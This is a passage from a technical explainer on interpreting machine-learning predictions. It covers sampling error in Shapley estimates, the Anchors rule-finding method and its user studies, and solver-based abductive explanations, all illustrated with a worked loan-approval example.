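
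### How to tell whether the sample was large enough

With a dozen features, the best answer is not to sample. There are only 4,096 subsets, fewer than some of the samples above.

Otherwise, the simplest check is to repeat the procedure several times with different random numbers and look at the spread of each score. The acceptable spread depends on what the analyst wants to claim. In the loan example, 36 random orders reduce the standard error of income's score to 0.05. This is half the gap between the scores for income and the payment record, which is just about enough to rank them. Reporting the score to within 0.01 takes 25 times as many orders. If two features swap places between runs, an honest report would call them tied.

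Repeating the whole calculation may take too long with a slow model. Rundel and colleagues' method gives an uncertainty for each score as part of its output, but that uncertainty is only as reliable as the Gaussian process behind it. Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples the subsets already evaluated and recomputes the scores each time. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, warns that the ordinary bootstrap assumes independent draws, and draws are not independent when an estimator never draws the same subset twice. If an analyst has evaluated all eight subsets of the loan applicant's features, the scores are exact, but resampling those eight would still give a nonzero error estimate.

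A small spread shows that more samples would give much the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. LIME with σ = 0.5 will settle on 0.01 for the applicant's income however long it runs. Fumagalli and colleagues make a similar point about estimators that fit boosted trees and report the trees' Shapley values without a correction. Even with unlimited evaluations, these values may never reach the model's own Shapley values. Comparing a few scores with exact ones, on a smaller problem or with superpixels merged into a dozen large patches, can reveal this kind of error.

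## Anchors: finding a rule that is enough for the prediction

A list of scores doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. Suppose a model judges the sentence "This movie is not bad" to be positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader may conclude that "not" makes a sentence more positive, but in a sentence with "not good" it has the opposite effect. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses this example to introduce a different kind of explanation called an anchor, which is a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the rest of the input contains. In this example, the model almost always predicts positive sentiment if "not" and "bad" are both present, and negative sentiment if "not" and "good" are both present. A reader can quickly check whether a new sentence contains both words in a rule, and if either is missing, the rule doesn't apply.

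### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions, all of them true of the input x. To test it, the analyst draws altered versions z of the input from a perturbation distribution, written D (a letter that earlier formulas used for the full set of features), and makes sure that the conditions still hold in each one. The precision of the rule is the share of these altered inputs that receive the original prediction:

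prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D given that A holds.

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95. Its coverage, cov(A), is the share of all inputs drawn from D to which it applies. A rule that fixes every feature has perfect precision but applies to almost nothing except x, so Ribeiro and colleagues look for the anchor with the greatest coverage. They can only estimate precision from samples, so the full definition allows a small risk δ that the rule falls short:

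maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This definition fits the three choices of Covert and colleagues. Features are removed by redrawing those that the rule leaves free. The behaviour to explain is whether the label stays the same, so u(S) is the probability that the model keeps its original prediction when the features in S keep their values and the others are redrawn. The summary technique is to find a small set S with u(S) ≥ τ. Minimal image representation, one of the 26 methods on their list, uses nearly the same summary, searching for the smallest part of an image that keeps the predicted probability above a chosen value.

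The smallest set of conditions does not always have the greatest coverage. A rule with one condition that holds for 10% of inputs covers fewer inputs than a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for 60%, which covers 36%. Searching for short rules is a shortcut that usually leads to high coverage.

### Two equally good anchors for the loan applicant

Suppose D redraws each of the three loan features independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If the original applicant has all three features, an altered version keeps the approval as long as it has an income or a home.

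| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| steady income | 1 | 0.5 |
| owns a home | 1 | 0.5 |
| no missed payments | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| steady income and owns a home | 1 | 0.25 |
| steady income and no missed payments | 1 | 0.25 |
| owns a home and no missed payments | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

Six of the eight rules are anchors at τ = 0.95, and two of them, "steady income" and "owns a home", tie for the greatest coverage. Fixing the payment record leaves the precision at 0.75, the same as with no conditions, because the record never changes the decision.

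Each of these two features is an anchor by itself, yet both got an occlusion score of zero. These results are consistent because a redundant feature can be enough for the prediction without being needed for it.

The tie is a weakness, though, because the method returns only one rule, and which one depends on chance. If the software estimates coverage from 10,000 draws, each estimate has a standard error of 0.005, so one run might give 0.503 for "steady income" and 0.498 for "owns a home", and the next might give the reverse. As in the preservation game, an applicant who sees one rule will not learn of the other.

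Refusals can need longer rules than approvals. For example, a lender refuses a renter with an irregular income and a clean record, who scores 0.3. Only one in four altered versions of this applicant gets the same refusal. Holding either the irregular income or the renting constant raises this to one in two, but an anchor must include both conditions, which give it precision 1 and coverage 0.25.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

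The search for an anchor would be easy if the analyst could compute the precision of every rule. But a sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, and estimating the precision of each one takes many runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the empty rule and build upwards:

1. Extend the current rule by one condition in every possible way.
2. Estimate the precision of each extended rule and keep the best.
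3. Test whether the rule that remains meets the threshold. If not, go back to the first step.

For the refused renter, the first round compares three rules whose true precisions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The second round adds a condition to one of the two rules with precision 0.5 and finds the pair of conditions with precision 1.

Most of the computing goes into the second step. Drawing the same number of samples for each candidate rule would waste many of them on obviously poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull means drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The result is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The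 machine's average result is the rule's precision.

Anchors uses an existing bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At every step, it draws one more sample for each of two candidates: the leader, which has the highest estimated precision, and the rival with the highest upper bound. Sampling stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0, the algorithm could keep sampling equally good candidates forever, such as the renter's two tied conditions.

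The letters KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a share p of n samples kept the prediction, the confidence interval contains every value q for which

n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β,

where a smaller δ makes β larger. These intervals are narrow when p is close to 1, which is where anchors have to be. Take the simplest case, a single test with δ = 0.05 and β = ln(1/δ), about 3. If every sample keeps the prediction, the lower bound is e^(−β/n), and it passes 0.95 after 59 samples. A Hoeffding bound, which is equally wide for all values of p, would need about 600. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, a workshop paper that preceded the 2018 method, had used Hoeffding bounds to compare candidates. (In practice β has to be larger than 3, because the algorithm compares many candidates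 and checks the bounds repeatedly.)

The third step separately tests whether the chosen rule is precise enough. The rule is an anchor if the lower bound on its precision is above τ, and it is not if the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the two bounds, the algorithm draws more samples until one of the bounds crosses τ, which can take a long time when the rule's precision is close to τ. By the same simplified calculation, confirming that a rule with an estimated precision of 0.96 exceeds 0.95 takes about 2,700 samples, compared with 59 for a perfect rule.

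### Beam search and the default settings

A search that keeps only one rule per round cannot undo a poor early choice, and it takes the first anchor it reaches instead of looking for the one with the greatest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the B best rules in each round and extends all of them. For a sentence of 20 words and B = 10, the second round compares 145 of the 190 possible pairs, and the third compares at most 180 of the 1,140 possible triples.

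The search continues after it finds its first anchor. It keeps the anchor with the greatest coverage so far and drops every candidate that covers less, since adding conditions to a candidate can't increase its coverage. In the loan example, it finds "steady income" and "owns a home" in the first round, and it ends there because no rule with two conditions covers more than 0.25.

The 2018 settings are τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues call them reasonable values and leave it to later work to test how much the results depend on them. An ε of 0.1 is fairly loose, since a rule can be selected in its round even if another candidate's precision is up to ten percentage points higher. An imprecise rule would still fail the separate final test against τ, but the loose tolerance can make the rule longer than necessary.

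In principle the search always succeeds, because a rule that matches the input exactly has precision 1. However, Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation for a widely available version of the method, describes an exception for tables. The software sorts numbers into ranges, so a condition may only require an age between 28 and 37, and the prediction can change within that range. Even the longest rule may then fall short of the required precision, in which case Alibi returns the failed rule with the greatest coverage. The same documentation calls ε "tau" and τ "threshold", so it is easy to confuse the two when copying settings from the paper.

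### What fills the rest of the input

Precision depends on what the altered inputs look like, and the method draws them differently for each kind of data.

For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The altered sentences are roughly grammatical and have the same length as the original. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the released code, by default, instead replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK", independently and with probability one half. Users of that release can choose to have a language model fill the gaps, but the paper's own scheme is not available. Alibi's version offers all three options.

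The default code for text also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage is slow to compute and the user may not have a collection of documents to compute it from.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that an anchor can leave out an important word when that word is repeated, because the method replaces each occurrence separately. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad", and a review contains "not" once and "bad" five times. If the rule fixes only "not", at least one "bad" remains in 31 of 32 altered reviews on average. The rule therefore has a precision of 0.97 and passes the test, although the label depends just as much on "bad". LIME avoids this problem by removing all occurrences of a word together.

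They also prove two reassuring results for an idealised version of the method that checks every possible rule. Words that the classifier ignores never appear in the anchor. For a linear classifier, the anchor consists of the words with the largest positive coefficients, with each coefficient weighted by the word's rarity across documents. In their experiments, the same held for neural networks with the gradient in place of the coefficient. For such models, then, an anchor is roughly the top of a ranked list of attribution scores, cut off where the words are enough for the prediction.

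For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the columns in the rule and copy all the others from a random row of the dataset. This is marginal removal, and it differs from their formal definition, which conditions D on the rule. Over the twenty past applicants, the rule "no missed payments" has a precision of 0.6 with marginal removal and 0.8 with conditional removal. With a threshold of 0.75, it would be an anchor only with conditional removal.

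For images, the features are superpixels, as in LIME, but the method replaces the superpixels outside the anchor with parts of another photograph instead of greying them out. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in the workshop paper that this gives more robust explanations than grey or dark patches, even though the resulting images look nothing like real photographs. Alibi can also fill each superpixel outside the anchor with its own average colour, which keeps some information about the original content.

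### Faults and habits that anchors revealed

An anchor can explain any yes-or-no fact about the output, such as whether a translation contains a certain word, as well as a class label. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that translates English into Portuguese. In Portuguese, the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. For "This is the question we must address", the anchor for the feminine form "esta" was "This", "is" and "question". When "problem" replaced "question", the system used the masculine "este" and the anchor included "problem", so the system had apparently learned to match the word to the noun's gender.

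Other anchors revealed faults. A system that answers questions about photographs answered "dog" when asked which animal was in the picture, and the anchor was the single word "What". The system nearly always answered "dog" to questions containing "What", even "What floor is featured in this picture?" In the workshop paper, a similar system answered "2" to almost any question containing "many" about one photograph. A user who saw only the original questions and their sensible answers would not have suspected either fault.

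An image classifier's anchor for "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog. The classifier was still more than 90% confident when other photographs replaced the rest of the image, including some that put the dog underwater or gave it a human body. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

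### The simulated users of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model will do with new inputs. They first simulated users on three datasets of census records with incomes, records of released prisoners, and loans from the website Lending Club. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. The anchor user predicts only when the rule applies. A naive LIME user applies the linear explanation of one input to every other input, however different. A third user also uses LIME, but predicts only when the linear model's output passes a threshold, which the researchers tuned until this user's precision matched the anchor user's.

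The table gives the range over the three models, in percent.

| Dataset | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 95.6–96.2 | 79.6–81.0 | 7.6–10.7 | 17.3–21.6 |
| Released prisoners | 93.4–95.8 | 65.7–76.6 | 1.1–6.8 | 1.5–17.3 |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7 | 77.0–80.2 | 16.6–28.6 | 5.4–12.2 |

Anchors were far more precise than naive LIME in all nine cases. But this is a weak comparison, because LIME is only meant to describe the model near one input. The tuned user is a fairer comparison on coverage, where LIME covered more inputs in five cases and anchors covered more in four. However, real people could not tune LIME this way, since the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at the test data.

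A single anchor usually applies to few inputs. One remedy is to show several, chosen greedily so that together they cover as many inputs as possible. On the prisoner data, the average anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% of inputs, but ten chosen this way covered about half. In the workshop paper, two rules covered 65% of the census data and 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions. Such models behave simply over much of the data, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this favours anchors.

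### The study with 26 students

The 2018 paper also reports a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For each of two tables, the students looked at ten predictions, then saw one explanation and later a second. After each round, they predicted the model's output for ten new rows. For two photographs, they predicted a system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing one explanation. Each student used LIME for some tasks and anchors for others, and was told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

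Each cell in the table below gives the LIME figure, then the anchor figure. "Answered" is the share of cases in which the students made a prediction, which the paper calls perceived coverage. The next column is that share multiplied by the precision, which is roughly the share of all cases that the students predicted correctly.

| Task | Precision, % | Answered, % | Correct out of all cases, % | Wrong out of all cases, % | Seconds per prediction |
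|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, one explanation | 68.3 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 43.1 | 61 / 43 | 28 / 0 | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Incomes, two | 89.9 / 87.4 | 78.5 / 62.3 | 71 / 54 | 8 / 8 | 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Prisoners, one | 98.1 / 97.8 | 55.4 / 24.6 | 54 / 24 | 1 / 1 | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Prisoners, two | 72.9 / 95.8 | 63.1 / 45.4 | 46 / 43 | 17 / 2 | 24.4 / 19.2 |
| First photograph | 57.5 / 93.0 | 71.5 / 31.9 | 41 / 30 | 30 / 2 | 8.6 / 5.4 |
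| Second photograph | 76.3 / 98.9 | 54.2 / 27.3 | 41 / 27 | 13 / 0 | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Anchors gave higher precision in four of the six comparisons. LIME gave slightly higher precision on incomes with two explanations and on prisoners with one. On the first photograph, students' precision with LIME was lower than the 61.5% they had reached with no explanation. Anchors were faster to use in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 students preferred them.

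The columns for all cases show that students answered much less often with anchors than with LIME. They therefore made fewer correct predictions in every comparison, but in most comparisons they also made far fewer mistakes. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong guess about the model is dangerous and an unanswered question is not, but they look less good if the user has to predict the model's behaviour on every input.

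### Later user studies

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object to two features of the 2018 study. Users could answer "I don't know", which favours explanations that apply to very few inputs, and the models were usually right, so users could do well by guessing the true answer. In Hase and Bansal's tests, users had to predict every case, and the model was wrong in half of them. They compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the examples. Their 32 students gave more than 2,100 responses about film reviews and census incomes.

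Anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the reviews and 5.0 on the incomes, but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by 1.0 on the reviews and 11.3 on the incomes, and the gain on the incomes was significant. The six-point gap between the two methods on the incomes could easily be chance, because each gain has a margin of error of almost nine points, so it doesn't establish that LIME is better than anchors for tables. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME scored 4.8 on the reviews and 5.4 on the incomes, while anchors scored 3.9 and 5.0, so these students did not show the preference for anchors seen in 2018.

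One test item shows a limit of sufficient rules. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the verdict on an edited sentence in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had also changed. The anchor didn't help, because it only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet". The verdict changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the explanation methods were correct. To predict the effect of a change, users need to know which features the prediction depends on, and an anchor doesn't show this.

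*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the comparison with software in place of students. After training on 1,000 examples with explanations, the software agent predicted the model's output perfectly with LIME and 93.7% of the time with anchors. Hase and Bansal's students had reached 81.9% and 75.8% on the same kind of task. Software doesn't forget or misread a rule, so its lower score with anchors suggests that they carry less usable information for predicting every input.

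*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of whether explanations help people notice an unfair model. Its 818 participants, who had no expertise in machine learning, saw loan decisions explained with five tools, including LIME, SHAP and anchors. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Liking an explanation, or trusting a model more after seeing one, is therefore poor evidence that the explanation worked. Some questions that measured understanding, such as which feature had the most predictive power, are easier to answer from scores than from an anchor, because an anchor does not rank its conditions.

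### Rules that are too long, empty or in conflict

If a prediction is a close call, almost any change to the input can reverse it, so the anchor has to fix nearly everything. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor had nine of twelve possible conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, and we learn little from it except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful for such predictions. Predictions of very rare classes can have the same problem.

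The length of a rule depends on the decision threshold, as the loan example shows. If the lender raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the applicant with all three features still scores 0.9 and gets her loan. But income or home ownership alone is no longer enough, because without the clean payment record she would score 0.7. Her best anchors become "steady income and no missed payments" and "owns a home and no missed payments", each with half the coverage of the old ones. The payment record, which was irrelevant at the old threshold, is now essential, even though her score has not changed.

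At the other extreme, the anchor can be empty. If a model approves 97% of altered applicants, a rule with no conditions already has a precision of 0.97. According to Alibi, this is typical of datasets in which one class is much more common than the others. An empty anchor shows that the prediction is close to a default. Looking for the features behind the prediction would require a higher threshold or a different set of altered inputs.

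Two anchors can also contradict each other. A review that calls the food "not bad" and the service "not good" satisfies both rules from the start of this section, one predicting a positive label and the other a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because each rule has high precision, and they recommend warning the user if one occurs and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Their argument is good for tables, because if two conflicting rules both have a precision of 0.95 under the same distribution and cover equally many inputs, then at most a tenth of the inputs that satisfy one can also satisfy the other. It is weaker for text, because each anchor's precision is measured on altered versions of its own sentence, and the mixed review may be unlike anything in either set of altered sentences.

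### Faster searches

Every explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. But the method needs thousands of model runs, so it is much slower with a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per film review with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

MAnchors saves time by reusing rules from earlier explanations. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it looks up the most similar input in the store. If the two are similar enough, it adapts the stored rule by swapping each feature for its closest match in the new input. For example, the rule "best" from one review might become "nice" in another. It then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule's precision reaches 0.95. Because it tests the finished rule's precision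 on the new input, a poor match makes the rule longer but not less precise.

| Model and task | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 513 | 59 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), film reviews | 270 | 59 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), news topics | 259 | 89 | 2.9 |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 | 19 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8, images | 61 | 32 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, census incomes | 8.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

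The gain is greatest when each model run is slow. However, the rules are somewhat worse. For Llama, the average anchor grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma on film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of almost a quarter, which Yu and colleagues call modest. The explanation of an input can also depend on which inputs the software explained earlier, so the reasons a lender gives one applicant could depend on which other applications it had already explained.

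Yu and colleagues use δ = 0.6 and describe it as the default for anchors, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition in both papers, δ = 0.6 requires only a 40% chance that the rule reaches the precision threshold, instead of 95%. Both methods in the comparison used the same value, so the speed-ups are fair, but both would probably take longer at δ = 0.05.

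## What an anchor's guarantee covers

An anchor's guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse because both are 95% under the 2018 settings. The threshold τ limits how many exceptions a rule may have, while 1 − δ is the confidence that the rule meets that threshold. In their workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. "Probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately" to τ.

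Suppose a lender explains 1,000 decisions this way. On average, up to 50 of the rules may have a true precision below 0.95 and have passed the test by chance. Each of the other rules may still fail for up to 5% of the altered inputs that satisfy it. Drawing more samples can reduce the number of rules that pass by chance, but it does not remove the exceptions that the threshold allows.

Both probabilities refer only to inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution D. They say nothing about real applicants unless D resembles them.

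### The same rule under different distributions

The lender approves anyone with a steady income or a home. The table gives the precision of three rules under three choices of D, for the applicant who has all three features.

| How D fills in income and home | No conditions | No missed payments | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each present 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Independently, each present 80% of the time | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
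| Copied together from one of the twenty past applicants | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

In the second row, an altered applicant lacks both income and home only 4% of the time, so the rule with no conditions passes at τ = 0.95. Every approved applicant then gets the empty anchor, which contains no information about her. Someone who used it to predict decisions for people like the past applicants would be wrong 40% of the time, even though the guarantee holds for D.

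Requiring at least one condition does not solve the problem. "No missed payments" also has a precision of 0.96 in the second row, and if it holds more often under D than the income or home condition, it has the greatest coverage of the three single conditions. The applicant would then be told that her payment record was enough for approval, although the decision never depends on it.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define an explanation's sufficiency as the share of inputs satisfying it that receive the same prediction. For an anchor, this is its precision under the distribution of inputs that arise in use. They point out that this distribution may be unknown when the model is trained, so users may need to remeasure sufficiency in each new setting. For example, explanations of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore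 marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

"Steady income" has no exceptions, so its precision is 1 in every row no matter how often D draws any particular input.

### What anchors select for known text classifiers

For text, the default D blanks out each word outside the rule half the time. Lopardo and colleagues studied an idealised method that finds the shortest rules that reach the threshold, then chooses the most precise of them.

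The number of occurrences at which a repeated word drops out of the anchor depends entirely on D and τ. If a word occurs m times, at least one copy remains with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. This is 0.94 for four occurrences and 0.97 for five, so at τ = 0.95 the word drops out once it occurs five times. At τ = 0.99, it would drop out at seven occurrences for the same classifier. In most of 100 runs of the released software on a classifier that requires both "very" and "good", the cut-off was five.

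For a linear classifier, the score of an altered review is a sum of many independent terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of word j weighted by the word's rarity, mⱼ the number of times it occurs, aⱼ the number of those occurrences that the rule fixes, and λ₀ the classifier's constant. Then

prec(A) ≈ Φ( [λ₀ + ½ Σ wⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)] / √[¼ Σ wⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average score of the altered reviews and the denominator is its standard deviation. Fixing a word with a positive coefficient raises the average and narrows the spread, which is why the idealised method picks the words with the largest positive wⱼ first.

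The released software follows this pattern only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors for a logistic model with the same number of top-ranked words, measuring overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on IMDB. For reviews the model rated positive with a probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a model is very confident, many different rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random. It can also select a word that the classifier ignores, which the idealised method never does.

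Lopardo and Garreau ran LIME and anchors on the same texts. For the review classifier described earlier, LIME gave weight to all three words that mattered, but the anchor was only "good", because that word is enough and is shorter than the pair "not" and "bad". In another test, the coefficients were 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and zero for all other words. LIME gave weight to both "good" and "love", while the anchor again contained only "good". So an anchor can leave out a second reason for the prediction as well as evidence against it.

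They also measured how well each method recovered the most important words of a logistic model. LIME did better and took less time. The test is fair for a method that ranks words but harsh for anchors, because an anchor only has to contain enough words to secure the prediction and can leave out other important ones.

### Proving that a set is enough

An analyst who can see inside the model can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions. An abductive explanation is a set S of features with two properties:

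- every possible input z with z_S = x_S receives the prediction f(x)
- no smaller set contained in S has the first property.

It is therefore a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. The proof comes from a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The analyst first translates the model into constraints. For boosted trees, each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree adds 1 to the score". The analyst then fixes the features in S and adds a constraint that the prediction must change. S is sufficient if the solver proves that no solution exists, since any solution would be a counterexample.

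Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, use a simple deletion algorithm to find such a set:

1. Fix all the features.
2. Drop one feature and ask the solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is one, restore the feature. If not, leave it out permanently.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature.

For the loan applicant with all three features, the algorithm makes three calls to the solver:

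| Feature dropped | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady income | home, clean record | none, since the score is always 0.9 | leave out |
| owning a home | clean record | (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.3 | restore |
| no missed payments | home | none, since the score is at least 0.7 | leave out |

The result is "owns a home". If the algorithm tries home before income, it returns "steady income" instead. As with anchors, the applicant sees only one of two equally good explanations, but here the order of the features determines which one.

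One pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when conditions are added. A feature that was necessary when more of the others were fixed is therefore still necessary when fewer are.

The set is minimal but not always the smallest. Suppose another lender approves anyone with a clean record, or with both an income and a home. For an applicant who has all three, if the algorithm drops the clean record first, it ends with income and home, although the clean record alone is enough to guarantee approval. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the deletion algorithm needs one solver call per feature, while finding the smallest set may need exponentially many rounds.

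The proof covers the class but not the model's confidence. "Owns a home" guarantees approval with a score of at least 0.7, but the applicant's own score is 0.9. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) therefore uses the solver to find the lowest score consistent with the fixed features, and drops a feature only if that score stays above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.8, the algorithm in the table would restore the payment record and return "owns a home and no missed payments". In the paper's experiments on boosted trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the original prediction had. Explanations computed with the limit guaranteed more and were only slightly longer.

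### Checking anchors against exact methods

The same solver can check an anchor in one call, by looking for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example from a small model that classifies animals. The anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins", which was supposed to be enough for "reptile". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

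They then checked every distinct row of five datasets, using boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample, % | LIME explanations with a counterexample, % | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 80.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners | 99.4 | 94.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
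| COMPAS, reoffending | 84.4 | 71.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 85.3 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five datasets, most anchors were not proofs. The usual fault was that they were too short. At most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset were sufficient but contained a condition that the solver could remove. (The comparison with LIME favours LIME, because the researchers told it how many features to use, based on the length of an exact explanation.)

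These error rates do not show that the anchors broke their own guarantee. A rule with a precision of 0.95 is allowed to have exceptions, but this test counts a single counterexample among millions of possible inputs as a failure. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by citing the 2018 paper's informal description of an anchor, in which changes to the other features "do not matter". The test is a useful warning to readers who take that description literally and expect a proof.

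Some evidence suggests that anchors also miss the weaker target. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* cites an earlier study that counted the exceptions, at least approximately, and found a significant chance of a wrong prediction. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran the anchor software with its default threshold of 0.95 and reports that it failed to give precise and short explanations, whether the test inputs followed the data distribution or a uniform one. The anchors often included features that the decision tree had not tested on the path to its prediction. Such features are always unnecessary, because the tests along that path determine the prediction.

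### Which models a solver can handle

Exact methods can be faster than anchors on small models. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, compared the average time per explanation on 62 versions of 24 public datasets:

| Model | Abductive explanation, milliseconds | Anchor, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 | 3,800 |
| Boosted trees, 25 per class, depth 3 | 80 | 351 |
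| Binarised neural networks, up to 122 hidden units | 196 | 11,384 |

A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules, and a binarised network restricts its weights and signals to two values, which makes it easier to express in logic. These models are far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter language model on which MAnchors was tested. The time can also grow quickly with the number of features. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 8 seconds on average to repair an anchor and 63 seconds to find a smallest explanation.

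Researchers have extended the approach to other simple models. For example, *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) applies it to linear classifiers that can decline to answer. Chagas and colleagues' 2026 experiments still use boosted trees with two classes. Anchors remain usable for large or private models because they need only the model's outputs.

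### Allowing exceptions in a proof

A probabilistic abductive explanation allows some exceptions. It is a set of features that preserves the prediction for at least a chosen share of all inputs, such as 95%. It resembles an anchor under a uniform D, except that the analyst calculates the precision instead of estimating it, so there is no δ.

Calculating an anchor's precision exactly is generally harder than proving that the anchor always holds. One counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't always hold, but calculating the precision requires counting the counterexamples. Computer scientists generally believe that such counting problems are harder than finding a single solution. Decision trees are an exception. Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so the analyst can work out what share of the permitted inputs reaches each leaf and add up the shares for the leaves that give the prediction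 being explained.

Allowing exceptions also undermines the deletion algorithm, because adding a condition can lower the precision. Suppose an applicant rents, has a steady income and has no missed payments. If all inputs are equally likely, the model still approves 75% of altered versions of her application when nothing is fixed, but only 50% when "rents" is fixed. With a threshold of 0.75, suppose the algorithm drops her income first. The remaining conditions, "rents" and "no missed payments", have a precision of 0.5, so it restores income. It then drops the other two and returns "steady income", although the rule with no conditions also meets the threshold.

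To guarantee a minimal set, the analyst would also have to examine the smaller sets, whose number can grow exponentially. For practical use, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* recommends a faster approximation that meets the precision threshold but may keep an unnecessary feature.

### Proofs about people who do not exist

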